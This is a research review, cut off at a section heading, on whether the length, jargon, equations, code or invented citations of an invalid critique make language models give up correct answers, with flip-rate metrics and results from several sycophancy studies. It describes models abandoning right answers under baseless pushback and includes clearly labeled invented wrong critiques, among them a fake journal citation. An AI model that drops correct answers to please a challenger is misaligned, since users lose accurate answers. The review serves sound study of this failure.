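# Do length, technical jargon and formal trappings make wrong critiques more convincing to language models?

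## What is a surface feature of a critique, and how is its effect measured?

The text a large language model generates often reads as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. One common remedy is to have a second model, or a second copy of the same one, review the first model's work and object to any faults it finds. But reviewers also make mistakes, and language models tend to side with whoever challenges them, which researchers call sycophancy. A model may therefore abandon a correct answer because of a baseless objection.

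People find some objections convincing partly because of how they look. They take length as a sign of effort, and an equation or a citation as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. A language model can add these features to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so it matters whether they also sway the model that receives the critique. Most of what researchers know about the effect of form comes from judge models, which score or compare texts written by others and often favour the longer or tidier one. Deciding whether to give up one's own answer is a different task. Researchers have directly tested how length and citations affect that decision, but they have rarely done so for jargon, equations or code.

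### The author-reviewer loop

An author model answers a question. A reviewer model reads the question and the answer and writes a critique. The author model then reads the critique, with its own answer still in the conversation, and either revises its answer or keeps it. The cycle can end there or run again on the revised answer.

Working systems add safeguards around this core. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a loop for computer code in which a critic checks the reviewer's findings, so that the main model doesn't edit the code based on one reviewer's opinion alone. The reviewer and critic exchange text until they agree, then the main model edits the code and a new round starts. The loop stops only when the reviewer finds no flaw on first reading and the critic agrees at once.

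*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes an engineering design system in which running the program guards against bad critiques. When a program fails, a reviewer reads the error messages and sends a correction to the model that writes the code. In one case the correction introduced a new error, the program failed again, and the mistake was caught in the next round. A plain question about history or arithmetic usually has no program to run, so only the author model's own judgement can stop a bad critique from replacing a correct answer.

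Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, defined a model's critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". In their example, a shop sells razors at $4 for a pack of four and gives a second pack free, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. A model calculated the price per razor as if the buyer paid for both packs, and got 75 cents. The critique pointed out that the second pack was free, so eight razors cost $2 after the coupon, or 25 cents each. This critique is valid because the error it names exists. An invalid critique claims an error where there is none, or argues for a wrong answer.

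Experimenters usually have a model write the many invalid critiques they need. In the first stage of *Who Flips?* (2026), a model is told to argue for a wrong option of a multiple-choice question in a fixed number of sentences. In the second stage, a model answers the same question in a fresh session and, if it answers correctly, is shown that argument. Other studies give no argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates pressure messages, which disagree without adding information, from evidence messages, which supply a relevant reference note.

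### One objection in six forms

A surface feature is a property of a critique's form, such as its length or use of technical jargon, that can change while the critique's claim and reasons stay the same.

An author model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but adding them counts six numbers twice (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) because they are multiples of both. The author model correctly answers 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A reviewer model objects that the 6 should not be subtracted and the answer is 53. The six versions of this objection below are invented for illustration.

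1. One plain sentence: "You should not subtract the 6, so the answer is 53."

2. A padded paragraph: "Thank you for setting out the working so clearly. The question asks for the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. Your working starts with the multiples of 3, of which there are 33, and goes on to the multiples of 5, of which there are 20. Up to this point everything is in order. After that, however, the working subtracts 6, and this is the step that needs another look. You should not subtract the 6. If you leave that step out, the total comes to 53, and the final answer should therefore be 53 and not 47."

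3. Dense jargon: "The cardinality of the intersection does not enter the enumeration with negative sign; the cardinality of the union is accordingly 53."

4. An equation, with A for the multiples of 3 and B for the multiples of 5:

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| = 33 + 20 = 53$$

5. A code snippet:

```python
threes = sum(n % 3 == 0 for n in range(1, 101))
fives = sum(n % 5 == 0 for n in range(1, 101))
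print(threes + fives)   # prints 53
```

6. An invented citation: "As Hartwell and Osei showed in the Journal of Elementary Enumeration in 2019, you should not subtract the 6, so the answer is 53."

The claim is equally wrong in all six. The jargon restates the plain sentence in technical terms. The equation relies on a rule that holds only for sets with no members in common, but 15 belongs to both sets.

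The code runs without crashing and prints 53. But it adds the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, which counts multiples of both twice, and the question asked how many integers are divisible by either. A program that tested each number once, with the condition `n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0`, would print 47. Running a program confirms that the computer carried out the instructions, but not that they were the right ones for the question. The safeguard in the engineering loop would miss this error because nothing crashes.

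Suppose the reviewer had instead written, "You should not subtract the 6, because no number is divisible by both 3 and 5." This version differs from the plain sentence in content, because it adds a false reason that the author model can test against the number 15. Ordinary critiques tend to get longer by adding reasons like this, so longer critiques usually contain more argument.

Citations and code are harder to classify as surface features than padding is. A citation adds the claim that someone else has established the point, which would be a reason to reconsider if the article existed and were sound. Code output can pass for an independent check. Both count as surface features here because the article does not exist and the program computes the wrong quantity, so neither supports the claim. An author model with no search tool cannot easily find out that the article does not exist, but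 it can find the program's error by reading three lines of code.

An experiment can isolate form by replacing an argument with filler of the same length. Huang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, but with the model's own earlier answer rather than a critique. They planted a rationale for a moral verdict in that answer and tested whether it helped the model hold the verdict when a user disagreed. The rationale helped a little on average. Filler of equal length, which asserted careful deliberation but contained no argument, provided much of the same benefit. This result is not evidence about critiques, but the same technique can be applied to them directly.

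### Three measures and why one is too few

To measure what a critique does, an experimenter sorts the author model's first answers into right and wrong, and gives the right ones an invalid critique and the wrong ones a valid critique. Two rates follow. The flip rate F is

$$F = P(\text{answer abandoned} \mid \text{first answer right, critique invalid})$$

and valid-critique acceptance A is

$$A = P(\text{answer corrected} \mid \text{first answer wrong, critique valid}).$$

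Discrimination is the difference between them:

$$D = A - F.$$

The two rates have several names. Ma and colleagues call them unsupported-yielding and rational-updating. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, call them harmful and beneficial revision, and Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls them false reversals and successful corrections. Counting rules also differ, so two laboratories could report different flip rates for the same replies. For example, an author model can withdraw a right answer without adopting a wrong one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) counts a flip only when the model commits to a wrong answer, which excludes withdrawn and unclear replies. A human reader found a plainly correct answer in 7 of 12 replies that the paper's automatic grader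 had called unclear.

Now take some invented numbers. Suppose that adding equations to critiques has this effect on an author model:

| Invented example | Flip rate | Valid-critique acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain critiques | 30% | 60% | 30 pp |
| The same critiques with equations | 40% | 70% | 30 pp |

The equations have made the model more compliant with both sound and unsound critiques, by 10 percentage points (pp) each, so it tells them apart exactly as well as before. The flip rate alone would suggest that equations make the model more gullible, while acceptance alone would suggest that they help it learn from its mistakes. Discrimination alone would not show the change, because it stays the same. It would also be zero both for a model that never revises and for one that adopts every correction it receives. If the flip rate had risen to 40% while acceptance stayed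 at 60%, discrimination would have dropped to 20 pp, and the equations would have damaged the model's judgement.

Bui combines the two rates into balanced accuracy, ((1 − F) + A)/2, because an agent could avoid every false reversal by ignoring all feedback. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + D)/2, so it is discrimination on a different scale. It is 0.65 in both rows of the table.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers detect faint signals, makes the same distinction between judgement and readiness to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and the criterion as c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), where H is the rate of acting when one should, FA is the rate of acting when one should not, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If acceptance stands in for H and the flip rate for FA, the invented model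 has a d′ of 0.78 in both rows, while its criterion moves from 0.14 to −0.14, from a slight bias against acting to a slight bias towards it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction to models that check others' recommendations. Such a model can become more accurate because it better distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones or only because it rejects recommendations more readily, and the two cases need different remedies.

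The simple difference D agrees with d′ in this example because the numbers are symmetrical. If the flip rate rose from 5% to 15% and acceptance again rose from 60% to 70%, D would stay at 55 pp but d′ would fall from 1.90 to 1.56, because a rise from 5% to 15% changes d′ more than a rise from 60% to 70%. It is therefore useful to look at both measures for author models that seldom flip.

A general increase in compliance can still leave an author model with fewer right answers when discrimination is unchanged. For example, a model might start with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, with every right answer receiving an invalid critique and every wrong one a valid critique. It ends with 560 + 120 = 680 right answers at the rates in the first row, and 480 + 140 = 620 at those in the second. The more often the model is right to begin with, the larger the net loss of right answers from a general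 increase in compliance.

Real data also show why both rates are needed. Before any intervention, Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave up 70.5% of its right answers on average under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading a reference note. For Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. Acceptance is nearly the same for the two models, but discrimination is about −10 pp for Llama and +37 pp for Qwen. When they then trained the Llama model to resist pressure, its yielding on one fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but its response to the reference notes fell even more, by 53.7 points.

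There is a complication in reading D as an absolute score. Qu and colleagues showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision stood at 62.9%, against 15.6% when the peers were split. Unanimous right answers raised beneficial revision only from 32.7% to 51.5%. As they point out, the comparison is not quite fair, because harmful revision concerns questions the model could already answer and beneficial revision concerns questions it had failed, which are probably harder. For a study of surface features this is less of a worry. The quantity of interest is the change from the plain version to the dressed one,

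$$\Delta F = F_{\text{feature}} - F_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{feature}} - A_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \Delta D = \Delta A - \Delta F,$$

and if both versions go to the same model on the same questions, the difference in difficulty is on both sides of each subtraction.

### How far a critique gets with no trappings at all

The plain version needs a baseline too, because language models change their answers even when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's challenge and once with only that line deleted, and counted the difference in flip rates as the effect of the challenge. On hard arithmetic items, one model changed up to 26% of its answers with the line deleted, and these changes would have been counted as effects of the challenge if the raw flip rate had been used.

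Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, measured the effect of a verdict given without reasons. The task was to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients, with molecules written as strings of characters. The reactions came from US patents, with 40,000 used for training and 5,000 for the test. An answer counted as right only if it matched the recorded product exactly.

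They trained the author model from Qwen3-8B in three stages. In S1, it learned from explanations of all the training reactions, written by a larger model, Kimi K3, which was shown the product. In S2, it made eight attempts at each training reaction and learned from those that reached the right product. In S3, they drew sixteen attempts per reaction, paired a right one with a wrong one where they could, and trained the model to prefer the right one. Accuracy on the test reactions rose from 1.2% before training to 31.0% after S1, 38.9% after S2 and 42.8% after S3.

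After the model's first answer, the researchers sent a second message, regardless of whether that answer was right, and sampled eight replies to each version of the message. One version simply stated that the answer was incorrect and asked for the correct product. Another attributed the verdict to an evaluator, and a neutral one asked the model to review its work. For comparison, the researchers had the model answer again without any feedback or its earlier answer.

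| Condition | Right answers lost, S1 / S2 / S3 | Wrong answers repaired, S1 / S2 / S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7 / 3.2 / 3.6% | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.8% |
| Mild doubt | 10.6 / 7.8 / 11.7% | 2.8 / 2.9 / 3.9% |
| Told wrong | 31.0 / 21.5 / 32.3% | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.4% |
| Marked wrong by an evaluator | 26.6 / 19.9 / 30.1% | 5.2 / 5.6 / 5.8% |
| Fresh attempt, no feedback | 41.8 / 28.0 / 25.1% | 17.2 / 17.7 / 17.4% |

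The two flat verdicts made the model abandon roughly 20 to 32% of its right answers and repair about 6% of its wrong ones. In the told-wrong condition, discrimination is −25, −16 and −26 pp at the three stages. Part of this gap is built into the task, because a model that abandons a right answer always loses it, while a model that abandons a wrong one still has to find the right molecule among a vast number of candidates. The message was also the same in both cases, so the model could only tell a true verdict from a false one by rechecking the chemistry. It seems to have made poor use of the chance to recheck, since a fresh attempt repaired about 17% of wrong answers, compared with about 6% after a verdict.

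Better training on the task did not make the model more resistant to the flat verdict. After S1, the model lost about five times as many right answers with the flat verdict as with the neutral review, and after S3 it lost about nine times as many. Naming an evaluator did not strengthen the effect. The model lost slightly fewer right answers at every stage when the message named one, although the wording of the two messages also differed in other ways.

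The study is limited because Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once and, although they also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, tested only the smaller one for its response to feedback. The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when the model received the second message, it could see its previous answer but not how it had reached it. Still, the lopsided pattern appears on other tasks. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback. When they started out wrong, the same pushback led them to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases.

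Stronger models keep more of their correct answers when challenged, though not uniformly. Bui asked five of Google's Gemini models to judge whether code met its requirements, then followed each judgement with a complaint that named no failing case. Across two sets of coding tasks, the models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so in signal-detection terms they shifted their criterion but barely discriminated between the two. On very hard academic questions, the share of right answers lost to a mistaken challenge ranged from 70.2% for the smallest model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, to 7.5% for the largest, 4.0 Argon. A surface feature has little room to raise a flip rate of 70%, whereas an extra 10 points would more than double a rate of 7.5%, so each author model has to be compared with its own baseline.

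## Does a longer invalid critique change more answers, and is length itself the cause?

Experiments so far have had mixed results on whether longer invalid critiques change more answers, and much of the difference comes from what the extra words contain. Length is hard to vary alone, because shortening a critique usually removes reasons too.

### From one sentence to ten

The largest test is *Who Flips?*, which challenges models with model-written arguments for wrong answers. The researchers took 2,052 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and asked seven models to argue for each wrong option in exactly 1, 3, 5 and 10 sentences. In the main condition, each model faced its own arguments, with nothing to indicate who had written them. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, but the prompt still allowed models to write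 out their reasoning before giving a final answer.

| Author model | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | Change from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.8% | −0.3 pp |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 69.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% | +2.7 pp |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 71.9% | +10.5 pp |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 36.0% | 39.2% | 45.8% | +9.5 pp |
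| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 21.3% | −3.8 pp |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 24.3% | 23.8% | 20.7% | −2.7 pp |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 15.7% | −3.4 pp |
| Mean | 48.4% | 47.3% | 48.5% | 50.2% | +1.8 pp |

Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten barely changed the mean flip rate, which rose from 48.4% to 50.2%. The effect varied by model, though. Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family flipped more often with longer arguments, by 10.5 and 9.5 percentage points, and most of each rise came between five sentences and ten. The three most stable models flipped slightly less often as the arguments grew. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 97% of its right answers at every length, so its flip rate had almost no room to rise.

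The researchers treat the three declines as statistically insignificant because the 95% confidence intervals at one sentence and at ten overlap. This criterion is strict, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is reliable. If the two rates were independent, the interval for the decline would be 3.8 ± 2.8 pp for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 ± 2.6 pp for Qwen3.5-35B, and neither includes zero. Longer wrong arguments may therefore be slightly less effective against these two models. Perhaps each added sentence gives a capable model another false statement to notice, but the experiment did not test that.

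Each model read arguments it had written itself, so the figures also reflect how well a model writes long arguments, as well as how easily they sway it. Qwen3.5-4B flipped 71.9% of the time after its own ten-sentence arguments, but 61.7% after ten-sentence arguments by the other six models. That is almost the same as the 61.4% for its own one-sentence arguments, so the rise from 61.4% to 71.9% may come from something peculiar to the long arguments this model writes. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, flipped slightly more often after other models' long arguments than after its own (48.8% against 45.8%).

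Other factors had larger effects than length. The flip rates of the most and least stable models differ by 80 pp, whereas no single model's flip rate varies by more than 10.5 pp across the four lengths. In the runs with ten-sentence arguments by other models, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. Adding one sentence saying that the challenged model had itself produced the reasoning in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7.1 pp on average, more than lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten did. For Qwen3.5-4B, the added sentence raised it by 18.7 pp.

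Better arguments of the same length also changed more answers. For each question, the researchers picked the ten-sentence argument that had flipped the most models, which raised the mean flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, because the researchers tested the arguments on the same seven models they had used to choose them. A confident tone didn't obviously help. Failed arguments contained more words such as "clearly" and "certainly" than successful ones, although this is only a correlation.

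Flip rates also varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, averaged over models, lengths and both ways of presenting the argument. Eight of the ten most stable subjects are in mathematics, physics or computing. The researchers suggest that models can verify answers in these subjects by deduction, while questions in the humanities leave more room for a plausible opposing argument. A flip on a moral question may also be a less clear-cut mistake than a flip on an arithmetic problem. The published figures pool all four lengths, so they don't show whether extra sentences matter more where an answer is hard to check.

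*Who Flips?* controls the number of sentences in an argument but not the number of words or reasons. At every length, it instructed the model writing the argument to make the "strongest possible case" for the wrong option, attack each of the others, and avoid hedging. Even a one-sentence argument was therefore supposed to contain a reason, and that sentence could be very long. The experiment covers one set of multiple-choice questions and a single round of challenge. It never offers a sound argument to a model that started out wrong, so it can't show how length affects a model's ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

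### From a bare answer to a full argument

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a much larger effect, and their shortest challenge contained no reasons. They put questions from five multiple-choice datasets to eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models, and kept each model's written reasoning. When two models disagreed, they used the reasoning of one to challenge the other. The wrong arguments were therefore mistakes the models made while trying to answer correctly, whereas the models in *Who Flips?* were instructed to defend a wrong option. When the challenged model's first answer was wrong, the challenge always came from a model with the right answer, so the experiment measured valid-critique acceptance as well as the flip rate.

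Three of the challenges were written in a formal style and gave all of the reasoning, about half of it, or only the final answer. Three others imitated the short remarks of an ordinary user. In a separate condition, the model acted as a judge, reading the question and both answers side by side and choosing between them. The table gives averages over the eight models. An answer counts as abandoned or corrected only if the model adopted the challenger's answer. The last column gives d′ calculated from the averages in the first two.

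| Challenge | Flip rate | Valid-critique acceptance | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 pp | 0.54 |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 pp | 0.45 |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 pp | 0.50 |
| Casual, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 pp | 0.56 |
| Casual, a remark on the first point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 pp | 0.53 |
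| Casual, "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 pp | 0.77 |
| Side-by-side judging | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 pp | 0.64 |

Among the formal challenges, the flip rate rose from 16.4% with the answer alone to 34.3% with half the reasoning and 45.2% with all of it. Acceptance of sound challenges rose even more, from 31.7% to 66.4%. Discrimination therefore improved by about 6 pp, but d′ barely changed. The reasoning mostly made the models more likely to switch answers, whether or not the challenge was sound. d′ is calculated here from averages over eight very different models, so small differences in it mean little.

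The average rise is fairly smooth, but individual models don't follow it closely. DeepSeek-V3 abandoned 3.0% of its correct answers when it saw only the rival answer, 22.5% with half the reasoning and 27.5% with all of it, so most of the increase came from the first half. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 10.1%, 9.6% and 23.5%, so half the reasoning was no more effective than none. This is a small exception to Kim and Khashabi's statement that persuasion rose with the depth of reasoning for every model and every measure.

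The truncated challenges lost reasoning as well as length, so these results don't show the effect of length alone. The researchers chose a random starting point in the first half of the reasoning, deleted a continuous run of sentences equal to half the total, and put an ellipsis in the gap. In their published example, the question asks which fallacy a sarcastic reply commits. The full challenge goes through four options and explains why three of them don't fit. The truncated one keeps only the opening, the last option and the conclusion, so it no longer explains why the model's own answer is wrong. The prompt also warns the model that parts of the reasoning are missing. A fall in the flip rate could therefore come from fewer words, weaker reasons or the visible gap in the argument. Replacing the deleted sentences with irrelevant ones of the same length would have helped to separate these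 causes.

### The same letter, with and without a form to fill in

Length does not explain the most striking difference in the table, which is between two challenges that each give a rival letter and no reason. The formal answer-only challenge changed 16.4% of right answers, while the casual "The answer should be C" changed 75.7%. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 3.0% and 69.5%.

Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive style of the feedback, but their appendix shows that the instructions changed as well. Every formal challenge includes instructions to assess the material, weigh it against the model's earlier analysis, and reply with only a letter in a fixed format. The answer-only version includes an instruction to assess "the following reasoning" even though no reasoning follows. The casual challenges in the published examples include none of these instructions. A reminder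 to consider its earlier analysis gives a model a reason to keep its answer that a flat correction does not.

The space a model has for its reply can itself affect whether it changes its answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the small open model OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when the experimenters began its reply with "The answer is (", which forced it to name a letter at once. With full replies, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers after pushback. Lengthening an already open reply had a different effect. Raising Qwen3-4B's limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) increased the share of wrong answers it corrected on MMLU from 12.3% to 43.2%. Across four such comparisons, the share of right answers lost changed by between −0.4 and +5.2 percentage points. A letter-only format could therefore explain part of the gap between the two bare answers, but there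 is no reason in these figures to think it explains all 59 points.

Two of the casual challenges allow a cleaner test of wording, because neither comes with further instructions. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is longer and sounds less certain than "The answer should be C", and it changed 42.5% of right answers, compared with 75.7% for the blunter version. So when a challenge gives no reasons, adding a few words of doubt seems to weaken it, even though it also becomes longer. Kim and Khashabi describe the blunter version as promoting right and wrong changes indiscriminately, because it changes right and wrong answers at similar rates. But its d′ is the highest in the table, so whether it is indiscriminate depends on the measure. Either way, it would make a model that is usually right abandon many correct answers.

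The side-by-side condition had the opposite effect. As judges, the models chose the wrong rival answer over their own right one 31.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% when the same reasoning arrived as a rebuttal in conversation. Seven of the eight models chose the wrong answer less often as judges, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. GPT-4o mini did so more often, at 35.7% as a judge and 26.8% in conversation. Kim and Khashabi conclude that conversation makes models more compliant. Here too the instructions differ. The judges were told to analyze both arguments before answering, while the models in conversation could reply only with a letter, so the chance to reason may explain some of the judges' better results. Still, if the same model can treat the same two arguments so differently, we can't assume that a length effect measured in judges also applies to models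 whose own answers are challenged in conversation.

Kim and Khashabi also considered whether models might be responding to the length of a full rebuttal and ignoring its quality. They took 319 cases from the full-reasoning condition and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the original argument and the rebuttal out of 25, with up to five points each for clarity, plausible premises, logic, evidence and depth. On average, the 187 rebuttals that succeeded scored 0.89 points higher than the original argument, while the 132 that failed scored 2.58 points lower. The difference is about half a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be chance.

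Better-argued rebuttals succeed more often in this analysis, but it does not compare rebuttals of equal length, so it leaves open whether length itself matters. A longer argument can earn more points for evidence and depth. The scorer is also a judge model, and such models often give longer texts higher scores. The sample also appears to mix sound and unsound rebuttals. Sound rebuttals presumably score higher, and the main results show that models accept them more often, so the correlation could arise even if quality had no influence on how a model treats wrong rebuttals.

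### Words without reasons

Testing whether length itself persuades requires adding text that contains no argument. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, after first trying the simpler method of letting one model write more. In their MMLU experiments, a persuader model explains why a wrong answer makes sense, and a second model that had originally answered correctly reads the explanation and answers again. When they raised the limit on the persuader's text, its messages grew longer and the second model usually adopted the wrong answer more often, though the rise was not steady. Zhao and colleagues warn that very long messages may bring diminishing returns or introduce irrelevant material that weakens the case. Raising the limit also lets the persuader add reasons, so this first test, like the others, can't separate the effect of length from the effect of added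 reasons.

Their second test fixed the argument and changed only the text attached to it. The persuader, Hunyuan-7B, writes out private thinking before its final message. The researchers sent the reader, always Qwen2.5-7B, the final message alone, with the thinking, or with a substitute for the thinking. Three of the substitutes had exactly as many tokens as the thinking they replaced: blank filler (normally used by software to make texts equal in length), a random string of tokens, and the persuader's conclusion repeated until it filled the space.

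| Text attached to the same wrong argument | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the question | 32.4% |

Blank filler had most of the effect of genuine reasoning, and its effect grew with length, from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. A repeated conclusion had a larger effect, rising from 62.3% to 77.1% over the same range. These results look like strong evidence that length causes a model to give up right answers, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret them.

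Length and repetition have separate effects, however. Twenty tokens of the conclusion raised the adoption rate by 16 pp over the plain message, as much as a full-length block of blank filler did. The researchers then held the attached text at 362 tokens, the average length of the original thinking, and varied how many times the wrong conclusion appeared in it, filling the rest with blanks. Repetition made little difference at that length. One appearance gave adoption rates of 73.2% to 73.8%, depending on where they placed it, and ten appearances gave 72.6% to 74.1%.

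Attaching thinking from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the argument less persuasive than attaching nothing, even though it too added text. The researchers suggest that flawed or contradictory reasoning weakens an argument. A stronger model's thinking about a wrong answer may well include doubts about that answer, which would undercut the argument.

The experiment is hard to apply to critiques. Real reviewers don't send hundreds of blank or random tokens, and such strange input may have confused the model more than it persuaded it. Twenty random tokens raised the adoption rate from 46.3% to 54.7%, while 20 blank ones raised it only to 47.0%, and it is hard to see how random tokens could persuade. Adding the filler without any argument for a wrong answer would show how much of the effect is disruption. This control is especially important because the right answer was always option A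 and the wrong target always option D, so any drift towards D caused by noise would look like persuasion. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two positions in a check, the pattern across models held but the absolute rates changed.

The setup also gave the reader little chance to reject the persuader's argument. The reader had to reply with a single letter, and the published prompt presents the persuader as another participant in an experiment and has no place for the reader's own earlier answer. The task is therefore closer to answering a question with bad advice in view than to deciding whether to withdraw an earlier answer. The substitution test, which used one pair of small models, shows that meaningless length can change answers under these conditions, but the effect might be much smaller with other models and freer replies.

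### Saying the same thing twice

In an older experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, 2024) added words without new content in a more natural way. They first recorded a model's answer from memory, then gave the model a sentence of evidence for a different answer, such as a wrong number of episodes in a television season. They repeated the sentence two or three times, or followed it with one or two paraphrases. The model could choose its remembered answer, the new one, or "uncertain". The table shows how often six models chose the new answer on Natural Questions, a set of questions about mostly well-known subjects.

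| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | With one paraphrase | With two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.8% | 94.5% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 59.9% | 75.2% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 77.5% | 80.9% | 79.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 93.1% |

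Exact repetition had a large effect on three of the models. GPT-4 accepted the new answer 48.0% of the time after reading the sentence once and 77.5% after reading it twice. The two LLaMA2 models accepted almost everything the first time, so repetition could raise their rates only slightly. Repetition could have raised ChatGPT's rate more, but it made almost no difference. Paraphrases worked better than exact copies for every model, although they also added no facts. Perhaps the models treat several phrasings as several sources agreeing, but the experiment did not test this.

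Adding invented details swayed GPT-4 less than repeating the plain sentence did. On a slightly smaller set of questions, GPT-4 accepted the new answer 49.2% of the time after the plain sentence and 58.6% of the time after three sentences that added made-up details, such as the title and date of a first episode.

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, in a setting quite different from a review. Li and colleagues told the model to choose "according to the given information", so it was partly following instructions when it took the new answer. They did not show the model its earlier answer or require that answer to be correct. The order of the options also mattered. In the main runs, the remembered answer always came first. When the new answer came first, LLaMA2-7B's acceptance of a single sentence on a second dataset of less popular subjects fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. GPT-4's rate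 on Natural Questions stayed at 48.0% for a single sentence, and two paraphrases still raised it to 80.0%. The researchers reran only the single sentence and the two paraphrases in this order, so the evidence on exact repetition comes from only one ordering of the options.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the conflict between *Who Flips?* and Kim and Khashabi comes from their different starting points. The shortest argument in *Who Flips?* already includes an attempt at a reason, while the shortest challenge in Kim and Khashabi includes none. Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. In Kim and Khashabi, it abandoned 34.5% of its right answers after a bare rival answer, 62.3% after half the reasoning and 80.3% after all of it. In *Who Flips?*, it abandoned 76.6% after one sentence of argument and 79.3% after ten. The questions and prompts differ, so the close match between the highest figures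 may be partly luck, but the results fit a curve that climbs steeply at first and then levels off.

The best-supported claim about length is that a challenge with some reasoning changes more answers than an otherwise identical challenge with none. In Kim and Khashabi's formal template, adding half an argument roughly doubled the average flip rate, and GPT-4.1 was the only one of the eight models that did not show this effect. The claim fails when the wording also changes, because "The answer should be C" gives no reason but changed more answers than any full argument. It is also uncertain whether the models were responding to the reasoning or just to the extra text, because nobody has yet tested empty filler like Huang and Zhang's in Kim and Khashabi's template.

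The evidence that adding more reasons makes a critique more persuasive is weaker. Going from half the reasoning to all of it added 11 percentage points in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, but the half version had a visible gap. In *Who Flips?*, where every argument was complete regardless of length, going from one sentence to ten added less than 2 points on average. Only the two small Qwen models became clearly easier to flip, while the most stable models became, if anything, slightly harder. A reviewer model that expands one bad reason into a page of bad reasons will probably be little more persuasive to a strong author model, though it may be more persuasive to a small one.

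Zhao and colleagues used blanks and Li and colleagues used repetition to change models' answers without giving any new reason. In both experiments the model had to pick from fixed options and had no earlier work of its own to defend. None of these experiments used the kind of padding a reviewer model would produce, such as the polite paragraph about multiples of 3 and 5 that restates the author's working before it objects. They also don't show whether padding helps a sound critique as much as an invalid one, because Zhao and colleagues gave their padded messages only to a model that had started with the right answer.

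## Does technical vocabulary make a wrong objection more convincing?

Jargon replaces the plain words in an objection rather than adding more, as padding does. This could make a mistake harder to spot, or make the reviewer model sound better informed than it is. A limited literature search found no experiment that changes only a critique's vocabulary and then measures whether an author model gives up its answer. The available evidence comes from people and models judging other parties' arguments, and it is too weak to show that jargon persuades by itself.

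### Precise terms, substitute words and formal tone

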